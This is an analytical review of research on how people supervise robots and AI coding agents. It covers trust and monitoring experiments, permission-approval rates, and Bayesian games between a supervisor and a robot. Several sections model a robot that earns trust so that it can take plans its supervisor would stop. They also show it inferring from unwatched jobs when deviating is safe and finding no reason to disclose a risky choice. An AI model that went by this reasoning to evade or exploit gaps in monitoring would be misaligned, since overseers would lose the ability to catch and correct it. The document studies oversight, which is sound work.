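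In these experiments, monitoring changed when the researchers changed the situation, so it isn't a fixed habit. But the experiments don't show how much two people differ when they face the same machine with the same record.

### Ten rounds with a robot

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, came closer to testing this, because they measured trust and monitoring repeatedly in the same people. Each of their 62 student participants supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. The robot had to reach a point on a map or fetch coffee. In each round, the participant could either watch the robot step by step, with a button to stop it, or label images for extra points.

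| What the participant does | Robot reaches its goal | Robot goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watches | +100 | +50 if she stops it, −200 if she doesn't |
| Labels images | +200 | −100 |

The −100 is a penalty of 200, less the 100 points she keeps for labelling.

Suppose a participant thinks the robot will go wrong with probability *p*, and expects to stop it in time if she is watching. Labelling then earns her 200 − 300*p* on average, and watching earns 100 − 50*p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.4, so if she cared only about her average score in that round, she should have watched only if she thought the robot was at least 40% likely to go wrong.

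Someone who watched a robot she considered fairly reliable may have been risk-averse. She may also have wanted to learn about the robot for later rounds, or taken seriously the instruction that her primary responsibility was to make sure the robot completed its task. The money was probably too small to matter much. Zahedi's thesis gives the bonus as 1 cent per point, but the instructions printed with a later paper on the experiment give it as 1 cent per ten points, up to $2. At the lower rate, the difference between 100 and 200 points was worth ten cents.

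After each round, participants answered four questions from Bonnie Muir's scale of trust in automation. They rated the robot's predictability and dependability, their faith in it, and their overall trust. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

They analysed 558 pairs of a trust score and a monitoring choice. That is nine per person, probably because they matched each choice with the previous round's score, and the first round had no previous score. Trust was higher on average when people chose not to watch, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.21, which means trust accounts for about 4% of the variation in choices.

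Zahedi fitted two models to these data. One sorts the trust scores into four levels and estimates a separate probability of monitoring for each.

| Trust score | Estimated probability of monitoring |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 57% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 28% |

The other is a logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve. It sets the log-odds of monitoring equal to *k* × trust + *w*, where *k* controls how steeply monitoring changes with trust. Zahedi shows the estimates of *k* and *w* only on charts, but the fitted probability of monitoring falls as trust rises.

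She tested both models on the 12% of the data she had held back, or about 67 choices. The four-level model had a log-likelihood of −43.4 and the curve had −44.6, where closer to zero is better. Guessing 50% every time would have scored about −46.4. Even the better model gave the choices people actually made a typical probability of only 52%, so a supervisor's trust score is a poor guide to whether they will watch in the next round.

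The correlation also doesn't show that anyone's trust or monitoring changed. Suppose that throughout the study, half the participants keep a trust score of 0.8 and watch in 40% of rounds, while the other half keep a score of 0.4 and watch in 60%. Across all rounds, the correlation between trust and monitoring would be −0.2, almost exactly the reported value. People who all started out alike and watched less as their trust grew could produce the same correlation.

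Another difficulty is that the trust score determined which task the robot did next. Anyone with a score above 0.75 got the same task, in which the robot carried coffee from one room to another. About three-quarters of the fall in monitoring occurs at that level of trust. That drop may have come from trust, something about the task, or both.

The reported p-value (p < 0.0001) is also too low. It treats every choice as independent, though each person made nine, and Zahedi reports about twice as many degrees of freedom as 558 observations allow. If each of the 62 people counted only once, a correlation of −0.21 would have a p-value of about 0.10. The correct p-value is somewhere between the two, depending on how similar each person's nine choices were.

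### A robot that earns trust and then uses it

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) had the robot use the link between trust and monitoring when planning. In their setting, the supervisor's map is wrong in places and the robot's is right. The robot can take the route she expects, or a more efficient one that looks wrong on her map. If she sees it taking the unexpected route, she will probably stop it and trust it less.

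The model has four levels of trust, with a probability of monitoring at each. If the robot takes the route the supervisor expects, trust rises by one level. If it takes a different route, trust falls if she is watching and rises if she isn't, because then she learns only that the job got done. The robot chooses routes that keep its total cost low over the whole series of jobs.

Under the monitoring probabilities the researchers estimated, the supervisor would have a 72% chance of seeing the robot take its own route at the lowest level of trust, but only a 23% chance at the highest. In the usual solution, the robot took the expected route at the two lower levels and its own route at the two higher ones. The supervisor's trust therefore lets the robot do things she would have stopped, with less risk of being seen.

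To test the idea, the researchers recruited 79 students and assigned each to a robot that behaved in one of four ways. The rules were the same as in the 62-person study, which Zahedi describes as part of a larger experiment. Three of the four groups add up to 62 people, so the two studies probably share most of their participants. Their similar estimates of monitoring therefore shouldn't count as a replication.

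| Robot's behaviour | People assigned | People analysed | Trust in the last round | Change in trust from first round to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 | rose |
| Always the expected route | 18 | 10 | not given | rose |
| Always its own route | 17 | 13 | 0.39 | no significant change |
| Random choice of route | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | no significant change |

This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it followed the same people from the first round to the last and the researchers controlled what each robot did. People came to trust a robot that behaved as they expected, at least at first. The experiment therefore shows that experience changes trust. It doesn't show how much monitoring changes as a result, because the researchers do not report how monitoring changed from round to round in each group.

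The researchers also excluded everyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because they judged that these people had seen too little of the robot. The reported statistics imply that this removed 27 of the 79 people. These people monitored the least, so they would matter most in a comparison of careful and relaxed supervisors. The rule excluded 44% of those whose robot always took the expected route and 45% of those with the random robot, but only about a quarter of the other two groups. If people stopped watching well-behaved robots because they trusted them, the exclusions removed some of the effect the researchers were studying.

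The trust-aware robot's total cost, including the minutes people spent watching, averaged 156, compared with 3,170 for the robot that always took the expected route. Most of that gap probably comes from one task. At the highest level of trust, the expected route had a cost of 500 and the robot's own route had a cost of 19, so six rounds on the expected route at that level would add 3,000.

Zahedi and Sreedharan acknowledge that their approach depends on the robot's map being correct. If the map might be wrong, they suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen when nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't encourage more trust than it deserves.

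### Developers and coding agents

The largest body of data on people overseeing machines now comes from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask permission before acting, so a developer makes dozens of small monitoring decisions a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

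Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If only 1% of commands deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The rise from 93% to 97% may reflect a more reliable agent or less careful users. The prompts may also have changed, because 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Whether these users seem careless or demanding therefore depends on which decisions are examined. A plan takes little time to read and affects everything that follows, so it makes sense to examine plans more closely than routine commands.

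Anthropic tested whether people refuse commands they should refuse by paying 1,053 testers and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

People may grow careless as they approve more prompts, but the pattern could also come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people at different points. Testers who approve everything quickly probably get through more prompts, so they would make up a larger share of those who saw the dangerous prompt later. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it used to support replacing manual approval with an automated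 checker that blocked 89% of the same commands.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomized study of different ways to set permissions. In one group, 34 participants each decided on seven actions that went beyond what the agent's task required, and they refused 60% of them. The difference from Anthropic's 13.6% is too big to be explained by the participants' attitudes. It more likely reflects how the two studies presented the dangerous actions and how many routine prompts surrounded them.

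Participants in another group first wrote their own permission rules, then saw only the actions those rules marked for a decision. They refused only 33% of the overreaching actions they saw, but because their rules had selected those actions, the lower figure doesn't show that writing rules made them careless.

### What changes as people gain experience

Anthropic has also compared new and experienced users across millions of Claude Code sessions. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), newcomers let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

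Experienced users approve fewer steps in advance but intervene more often while the agent is working, so they seem to have shifted from one kind of monitoring to another. How cautious they look compared with beginners depends on which kind we measure.

Anthropic said the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It added that the program asks for approval by default, so some users may be changing the setting to match a preference they already had.

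Alternatively, nobody may change at all. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 quit the program because they find the prompts tiresome, and all 20 automatic approvers stay, automatic approvers make up 40% of the experienced users. Only records that follow the same individuals over time can rule this out.

Figures from Anthropic's staff fit an explanation based on trust, or at least sensible sampling, somewhat better. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But they had less to correct, so they would have intervened less often even if they had watched as closely as before.

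Developers may also stop checking for reasons unrelated to trust. Those interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. They fit the robot study's description of a cost-minimising supervisor, but they may have differed from other users in the number of prompts they faced rather than in their attitude to risk.

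Others stop checking because they have automated the check. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) got tired of writing the same review comments and built a tool that checks for the problem before any code is saved to the project. The developer now spends less time monitoring, but the agent's work gets at least as much scrutiny as before.

Monitoring also depends on how much work there is to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If someone keeps reading for four hours a week while her agents' output doubles, the share she checks halves, so her monitoring intensity falls without any change in her trust or her attitude to risk.

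Time spent looking is an imperfect measure of monitoring, because people can look at a result and still defer to the machine. In a randomized trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured a randomly chosen option. They went with that option 86% of the time. Because the agent's option was random, its merits can't explain how often they agreed.

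### How much of the difference lies between people

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much supervisors differ. In the study, 203 developers rated how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Neither explained the remaining 70.3%.

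The inspection experiments give a similar figure. Rauhut and Junker's estimate implies that differences between inspectors account for 29% of the variation on the scale their statistical model uses. Wu and colleagues also got 29% when they refitted their own data with a model of that kind. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the first study recorded decisions in a game and the second recorded what people said about their jobs.

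If the share is around 28%, any two ratings by the same developer have a correlation of only about 0.28. Whether she lets an agent write tests unsupervised is therefore a poor predictor of whether she lets it plan unsupervised. Her average over all 11 activities measures her general tendency much better, with a reliability of about 0.81. Measures of risk preference also show a general tendency more clearly when they combine many answers.

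That general tendency may not be an attitude to risk. The developers answered only once, so the 27.6% includes every way they differed at that moment, such as their experience with agents, their employers' rules and how readily they tick the top of a scale. The 70.3% combines random error with each developer's pattern of trusting agents with some activities more than others, and one rating per activity can't separate the two. It doesn't measure change within people over time.

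Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft for *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) and found that those with more tolerance for risk, or more experience of AI, would accept more autonomy from it. Developers would accept less autonomy where they were responsible for the outcome. However, the researchers measured risk tolerance as part of people's disposition towards AI, which is close to measuring their willingness to accept its autonomy. They also asked how much autonomy developers would accept, not how much they monitored.

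Wu and colleagues' other results suggest that caution is less likely to be a single trait. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. If caution were general, developers who reviewed code carefully should also have been careful about commands.

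Developers who knew of dangers didn't review more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These results are hard to explain by risk aversion, because a risk-averse supervisor should become more careful when more is at stake. They may reflect workload, or the kind of developer who takes such jobs.

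On the other hand, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. The statistically significant correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.43, but they suggest that some people are more hands-off than others across several kinds of supervision.

The robot experiments can't yet give a comparable estimate. About a third of the 79 participants watched in three or fewer of the ten rounds, but the researchers don't report how often participants watched on average. If everyone had the same 42% chance of watching in each round, chance alone would put about a third of them in that group. If the average was 50%, chance would put only 17% of participants there, and the rest of the group would have to come from real differences between participants or from monitoring that fell as they gained trust.

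Zahedi's data include nine choices and nine trust scores from each of 62 people, which may be enough to separate a stable attitude from the effect of trust. Her models pool all the choices. She could instead give each participant a baseline rate of monitoring and compare each trust score with that person's average. The baselines would show how much supervisors differ, and the comparison would show whether the same person monitors less when they trust the robot more.

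## How does a Bayesian game represent supervisors who differ?

A robot that works for many people has to choose its plans without knowing what kind of person is supervising it. Zahedi and colleagues gave their robot probabilities for two types of supervisor, strict and lenient, and argued that the mix of risk-averse and risk-taking people in their first experiment justified this. Zahedi repeats the argument in her thesis.

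A Bayesian model may well be the right choice, but the experiment isn't a reason to use one, because strict and lenient supervisors differ in their safety standards, not in their attitudes to risk. Supervisors of either kind may be risk-averse or risk-seeking.

The experiment also couldn't have shown a split between strict and lenient people. Every participant lost money, at least on paper, if the robot took the risky plan, so the researchers made all of them strict. The 18 who watched too much and the 9 who watched too little were the same type but behaved differently.

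The researchers' robot knows the possible safety requirements but not which ones its supervisor holds. This uncertainty is a better reason to use a Bayesian game, and it was enough to justify one before they ran any experiment.

### Are risk-takers lenient?

In an earlier version of the study, the researchers suggested that people who take risks to earn more correspond roughly to supervisors who would let the robot carry out the risky plan. Because 15 participants sometimes monitored too little and only 5 were cautious, the researchers inferred a higher *r*, the share of possible supervisors who accept the risky plan.

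Sengupta and colleagues saw that this made their own solution look less important, because only strict supervisors need it. They argued that participants in a playful setting had no real money or reputation to lose, and that *r* was probably lower in real work. They had dropped this step by the 2021 workshop paper, and it isn't in the fuller text either.

It was right to drop the lenient supervisor type, because that type loses nothing when the robot takes the risky plan, whereas the 15 participants lost heavily whenever it did. People who are willing to take a risk still mind the loss if it happens.

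The reply about the playful setting is reasonable, but it undermines the inference more than the researchers acknowledged. If people would watch more if their reputations were at stake, then how much they watch depends on the stakes, and we can't infer anyone's safety standards from the number of people who watched little.

The researchers also define *r* as the share of possible sets of safety requirements under which the risky plan is acceptable, and suggest that a program could count these sets. But a robot choosing a plan needs to know what share of supervisors would accept it. In the delivery example, one of the two sets allows the shared tray, so *r* is 0.5. If nine out of ten supervisors object to the tray, though, the robot should use 0.1.

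### One robot, two kinds of supervisor

A higher *r* means that fewer supervisors need protection from the risky plan, but it also makes protecting them harder. The researchers didn't mention this second effect, though their payoffs show how large it is.

Suppose strict supervisors watch the execution with probability *q*. The risky plan saves the robot 4.26 if nobody stops it, and the robot loses 13 if a strict supervisor sees it. Lenient supervisors never stop it, so it doesn't matter how much they watch. The robot's average loss from being stopped is 13 × (1 − *r*) × *q*, and it keeps to the safe plan if this is more than 4.26, or in other words if

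*q* > 0.328/(1 − *r*).

For plan checks, where the robot loses 10 instead of 13, the figure on top is 0.426.

| Share of lenient supervisors (*r*) | Watching needed from strict supervisors | Plan checks needed instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 57% |
| 0.5 (the study's value) | 66% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 82% | impossible |
| 0.7 | impossible | impossible |

At the study's value of *r*, a strict supervisor who only watches the execution needs to do so with a probability of 0.655, twice the benchmark, which means just over 39 minutes of the hour instead of 20. A participant who chose 35 minutes watched far more than the robot in the experiment required, but would have watched too little for a robot that assigned some probability to her being lenient.

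Plan checks can't deter the robot when *r* is above 0.574, and watching can't when *r* is above 0.672. Estimating *r* from the 15 risk-takers and 5 cautious participants would have given 0.75, and no amount of monitoring would then have kept the robot to the safe plan.

Strict supervisors would still be safe if they checked every plan. The robot would keep proposing the shared tray and they would keep rejecting it, so each of them would lose 1.835 per job. When *r* is above about 0.59, they lose less this way than with any mixture of checking and watching that deters the robot.

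### When there is a pure equilibrium

These calculations assume that strict supervisors commit to a monitoring rate. If everyone chooses at the same time, the result depends on whether supervisors know their own type.

First suppose they do. A lenient supervisor then never monitors, because monitoring takes effort and she has nothing to prevent. A strict supervisor monitors if she expects the robot to choose the risky plan often enough.

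At *r* = 0.5 there is no pure equilibrium. If the robot takes the safe plan, strict supervisors stop checking, and the robot then does better with the risky plan. If it takes the risky plan, strict supervisors check every time, and the robot switches back to the safe plan because its average payoff is −18.54 with the risky plan and −17.80 with the safe one.

Above *r* = 0.574, the robot has no reason to switch back. At *r* = 0.6, for example, the risky plan gives it −17.54 on average even if every strict supervisor checks. The robot therefore always tries the risky plan, strict supervisors always check and reject it, and lenient supervisors do nothing. No one can gain by changing only their own choice, so this is a pure equilibrium.

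In Zahedi and colleagues' game, the supervisor has less information than this. She is unsure whether the robot's cheaper plan would break her own requirements, which makes sense if she knows what she wants but hasn't yet seen the plan.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors know their own type | strict ones check 85% of plans and lenient ones none; robot takes the risky plan 5% of the time | strict ones check every plan and lenient ones none; robot always tries the risky plan |
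| Supervisors don't know their own type | everyone checks 85% of plans; robot takes the risky plan 10% of the time | everyone checks every plan; robot always tries the risky plan |

If supervisors know their own type and *r* is 0.5, half of them check most plans and half check none. An observer could easily mistake the first half for risk-averse and the second half for risk-taking, although they differ only in whether they mind the tray. The split in monitoring alone therefore wouldn't show that the supervisors differed in strictness, even though a mix of strict and lenient people would produce it.

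The equilibria at *r* = 0.6 contradict the researchers' Proposition 1, which stated in the earlier version that the game has no pure equilibrium "with the probability of (1 - r)". The fuller text changed this to say that the game has no pure equilibrium when some possible supervisors would find the risky plan unacceptable.

The proof treats the supervisor types separately. A pure equilibrium exists with a lenient supervisor but not with a strict one. That would be correct for two separate games in which the robot knew the supervisor's type. But in a Bayesian game, the robot has to choose one plan before it knows the type, so the existence of an equilibrium is a property of the whole game. The researchers are right that there is no pure equilibrium at *r* = 0.5, but there is one at *r* = 0.6.

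The reworded proposition also conflicts with the researchers' own analysis. Just before it, they give a condition under which a supervisor who doesn't know her type would rather skip monitoring even though the robot takes the risky plan:

(1 − *r*) × 20 < 0.885 + (1 − *r*) × 0.95.

This holds when *r* is above about 0.954. At *r* = 0.96, 4% of the possible supervisors would still object to the tray, yet there is a pure equilibrium in which nobody monitors. Values of *r* near 1 may be highly unrealistic, as the researchers say, but the pure equilibria begin at 0.574, which isn't an extreme value.

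The pure equilibrium at *r* = 0.6 matters because the researchers argued for the trust boundary partly on the grounds that no pure equilibrium exists. In this equilibrium, strict supervisors reject every risky plan before the robot sets off, so they never get an unsafe delivery as long as the robot is honest and they spot every shared tray.

### Types built from monitoring habits

A more generous reading of the researchers' argument is that people differ in how much they monitor, and a robot that doesn't know how much its supervisor monitors should assign a probability to each possible level. On this reading, the types in the Bayesian game should be monitoring habits.

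Suppose all supervisors are strict, and the share with each habit is the same as in the first trial of the first experiment. The researchers don't report average intensities for the groups, so the intensities below are assumptions.

| Habit | Share of supervisors | Assumed chance of watching each job | Share after one unwatched job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 18/32 (56%) | 80% | 24% |
| Near the benchmark | 5/32 (16%) | 33% | 22% |
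| Light | 9/32 (28%) | 10% | 54% |

Before the first job, the robot's estimated probability of being watched is 0.53, the average across the three habits, weighted by their shares. This is well above the threshold of 0.328, so the robot takes the safe plan. More than a quarter of supervisors watch too little to deter the robot themselves, but they still get the safe plan because the others watch more.

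Suppose the robot learns after each job whether anyone was watching, and nobody watched the first. It updates the shares with *Bayes' rule*, multiplying each type's old share by the probability that a supervisor of that type would not have watched, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. For heavy watchers, 18/32 × 0.2 is about 0.11, and for light watchers, 9/32 × 0.9 is about 0.25. After rescaling, the robot thinks its supervisor is more likely than not a light watcher. Its estimate of the chance of being watched falls to 0.319, just below the threshold, so it takes the risky plan on the second job.

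One in five heavy watchers would miss the first job by chance, and the robot would then misjudge them. Most of these supervisors would catch the robot on the second job.

A supervisor's timing therefore matters as well as how often she watches. If she watches the first job, the robot's estimate rises to 0.72. She can then leave the next three jobs unwatched, and the robot will still take the safe plan on each, because its estimate doesn't fall below the threshold until after the third unwatched job. She has watched only one job in four, which is less than the benchmark requires.

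This only works on a robot that believes habits are fixed. A more sophisticated robot would realise that a light watcher has a reason to watch the first job, and would learn less from seeing her do it. Game theorists would then have to work out the supervisor's choices and the robot's beliefs together.

The example is also sensitive to the assumed numbers. If heavy watchers watch 75% of jobs instead of 80%, the robot's estimate after an unwatched job is 0.332 and it keeps to the safe plan. Deviating at 0.319 gains it only about 0.12 units on average, which might be too little to make a real robot or worker deviate.

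### What a full model needs

The robot cannot predict from a supervisor's past habit alone what she will do if the fine doubles or grading pays more. To allow that prediction, each type must include a parameter that explains the habit, such as the curvature of her utility function or the failure rate she expects.

The graduate student has $100 of her own and can either watch an unreliable machine or grade papers, with a $120 parcel at stake. One type of student has the square-root utility function and thinks the machine has a 15% chance of dropping the parcel. Another type cares only about the average payoff and thinks the chance is 20%.

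| Pay for an hour of grading | Curved utility, expects 15% | Straight-line utility, expects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | watches | watches |
| $25 | watches | grades |

The model also needs a *prior*, the probability of each type before any evidence, and a *likelihood*, the probability that each type would make each choice. Suppose the two types are equally common and each makes the choice listed for it in the table 80% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each type after an observed choice.

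When grading pays $20, both types are equally likely to watch, so an observer learns nothing about a student's type even after seeing her watch for a hundred hours. When grading pays $25, seeing her watch for one hour raises the probability that her utility is curved from 50% to 80%, and seeing her watch for three hours in a row raises it to 98%. An observer who has only seen her choices at $20 therefore needs to see her choose at a different rate of pay to learn her type.

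In the robot experiments, each participant faced the same payoffs in every trial, so the researchers could have estimated each person's habit but would have struggled to tell whether it came from utility or belief.

Zahedi and colleagues (2022) estimated the probability of monitoring at each of four levels of trust, which provides a likelihood. If a robot starts out thinking the four levels equally likely, one unmonitored job raises the probability it assigns to the highest level from 25% to 39%. The job does little to distinguish the other three levels, because people at those levels monitored about equally often. The types in such a model are levels of trust, so the model doesn't represent attitudes to risk.

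Trust also complicates the updating, because Harsanyi's types stay fixed during the game but a supervisor's trust may change from one job to the next. The modeler can allow for this by giving old evidence less weight. In the example with three monitoring habits, suppose there is a 10% chance after each job that the supervisor picks up a new habit, drawn according to the original shares. The robot's estimate after one unwatched job is then 0.340 instead of 0.319, and the robot keeps to the safe plan.

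The prior is probably the easiest part to get wrong. The shares of 18, 5 and 9 come from the first answers of engineering students who weren't monitoring anything. A company that used these shares as the prior for its warehouse supervisors would be guessing, although the guess would matter less as the robot observed more of each person's behaviour.

### A robot with private information of its own

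In the delivery game, the supervisor may know something that the robot doesn't, but the only thing the robot knows that the supervisor doesn't is which plan it chose. Real robots often know more about their surroundings than their supervisors do.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a human and a robot who each have private information. The human's private information, or type, is how much she values each outcome, and the robot's is the quality of the action it proposes. The robot either goes ahead or asks. If it asks, the human either trusts it or oversees, which in the main case means deciding whether to stop it.

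In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is damaged, but the operator can't tell from the floor. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage.

| What the operator sees afterwards | Chance if the bracket is damaged | Chance if it is sound | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | 70% | 0 | −1,000 |
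| The item drops | 20% | 0 | −700 |
| A normal pick | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| A faster pick | 0 | 80% | +500 |
| A faster pick, slightly misaligned | 0 | 15% | +200 |

The grab is worth −840 on average if the bracket is damaged and +430 if it is sound. With a 30% chance of damage, its expected value is +49, so an operator who relies on her initial estimate lets the robot go ahead even if it asks. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and the robot doesn't expect it to change her decision, so it doesn't ask. If the bracket is damaged, the stack probably falls.

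The failure disappears if the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged. The operator can then infer the damage from the question alone, and she stops the robot. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the operator minds the damage is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how rare damaged brackets are, because the robot incurs the loss from asking only when it finds one.

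Tong notes that the robot doesn't know how risk-averse the operator is. The model can represent risk aversion as decision theory defines it, because the values in the last column can be utilities. An operator with a more sharply curved utility function would count accidents as worse relative to successes. If accidents were twice as bad for her, she would stop the robot whenever she thought the chance of damage was above 20%, instead of 34%. In this example, she would therefore stop the robot if it asked.

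But in the two-type case that Tong solves in detail, the types are again a strict supervisor and a lenient one, much like those in the delivery game. The proposal harms the strict type when the bracket is damaged. The lenient type loses nothing on average whether or not the bracket is damaged, so she never has a reason to stop the proposal. Both types share the same estimate of the damage, so the solved case can't represent an operator who is cautious because she thinks brackets fail more often.

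Tong also considers repeated jobs, where an operator who sees the results learns about the bracket without being asked. In the warehouse example, even a normal pick raises her estimate of damage from 30% to 46%, because normal picks are twice as likely with a damaged bracket. Any result the damaged bracket can produce is therefore enough to make her stop the robot if it asks the next time, but the first result she learns from has a 70% chance of being a toppled stack.

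The robot learns about the operator more slowly than the delivery robot in the example with three habits, which could learn from every job because it could see whether anyone was watching. Here, the operator can't override the robot unless it asks, and it sees whether she was willing to step in only when it has asked. As long as it goes ahead on its own, its estimate of her type doesn't change.

The games differ most in the robot's interests. Tong's robot shares the operator's payoff, so it loses when the stack falls and gains by warning her. The delivery robot gains when nobody notices the shared tray. If half of supervisors are strict, announcing the tray lowers its average payoff from −13.54 to −18.54, so the robot has no reason to disclose it. Once a supervisor and Tong's robot both understand when it asks, she can take its silence as a sign that the bracket is sound, but she can't infer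 from the delivery robot's silence that nothing is wrong.

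## Do models that include risk attitudes predict or help people better?

A robot can estimate whether its supervisor will be watching by counting how often she has watched before. A model of her attitude to risk needs more data and more assumptions, so it is worth using only if it predicts choices that a simpler model gets wrong or makes the work go better. Roboticists and security researchers have tested such models, but mostly on people who were driving, stacking cups or playing attackers in a game rather than supervising.

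### Robots that expect people to avoid gambles

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared two models of a person working with a robot. In the *noisy rational* model, people usually choose the option with the highest average reward but sometimes make mistakes, as in quantal response. The other model, *cumulative prospect theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), adjusts both the rewards and the probabilities before averaging. Its *value function* shrinks large amounts and magnifies losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a gain of 10 points counts as 7.6 and a loss of 10 counts as −17.1. Its *weighting function* raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, so a 5% chance of a loss counts as about 11%.

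In the first study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most said they would stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. In the second study, 50 people chose which of two towers of cups to build with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most people chose the stable tower.

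The noisy rational model can't explain this, because it never gives the option with the lower average more than a 50% chance of being chosen. Prospect theory fitted the choices almost perfectly, but Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same choices they had used to fit it. The tower data amount to one number, the share of people who chose the stable tower, and a model with six adjustable parameters can match almost any single number. Their significance test for this study also has 29 degrees of freedom, so it seems to count the 30 sets of parameters they drew for each model rather than the 50 people who took part.

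The table shows how many certain points the unstable tower would be worth to different people.

| How the person values points and odds | Worth of the unstable tower | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average points | 21 | unstable |
| Square-root utility | 4.2 | stable |
| Prospect theory's value function only (1992 estimates) | 16.9 | stable |
| Value and weighting functions (1992 estimates) | 22.8 | unstable |

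With the 1992 estimates, prospect theory predicts the wrong tower because it weights a 20% chance of 105 points as 26%, while ordinary risk aversion predicts the right one. The study is therefore good evidence that people avoid some gambles, but not that a robot needs prospect theory to predict this behavior.

When one option was much better on average, people chose it in 93% of trials. Attitudes to risk mattered when the options were close, and a person gives up little by choosing the slightly worse one. But the robot can still lose a lot by guessing wrong. In a third study, ten people built towers with a real robot arm and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the arm used the noisy rational model, it kept reaching for the cup they wanted. When it used the prospect-theory model, they finished sooner and the arm travelled less.

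That is a real benefit, but each participant had already built ten practice towers. A robot that had counted their choices would probably have predicted the stable tower too.

### Learning a person's attitude from what she does

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the costs or rewards that would explain a person's actions. Most versions assume the person cares only about the average cost or reward. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. In their model, a person considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each action by its average cost under the worst of them. The graduate student who knew only that the chance of a drop was between 5% and 25%, and acted as if it were 25%, would fit this model. If the set contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral.

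Ten people in a driving simulator had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car had a 30% chance each of carrying on, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The drivers knew the four possible manoeuvres but not the odds. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and used it to predict another minute, which is a much better test than scoring it on the same data.

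The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars with 2.6% to 22% less error than a risk-neutral model of the same driver, or about 11% less on average. The gains were largest for cautious drivers and small for a driver who seemed risk-neutral. For the most cautious driver, the risk-sensitive model sometimes did worse when the cars were far apart. In one example where the cars were close together, which is when accurate predictions would matter most for a robot sharing the road, it correctly predicted braking and the risk-neutral model did not.

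In the fitted model, this driver's estimate of the chance of braking was between about 50% and 85%, although the true chance was 30%. The model predicts her driving, but it doesn't show whether she disliked risk or simply thought that the car braked more often than it did.

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. Ten people held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target. The robot would either help or push sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%. Five people braced against the push almost every time, and the researchers called them strongly risk-averse. The other five braced more often as the chance of a push rose.

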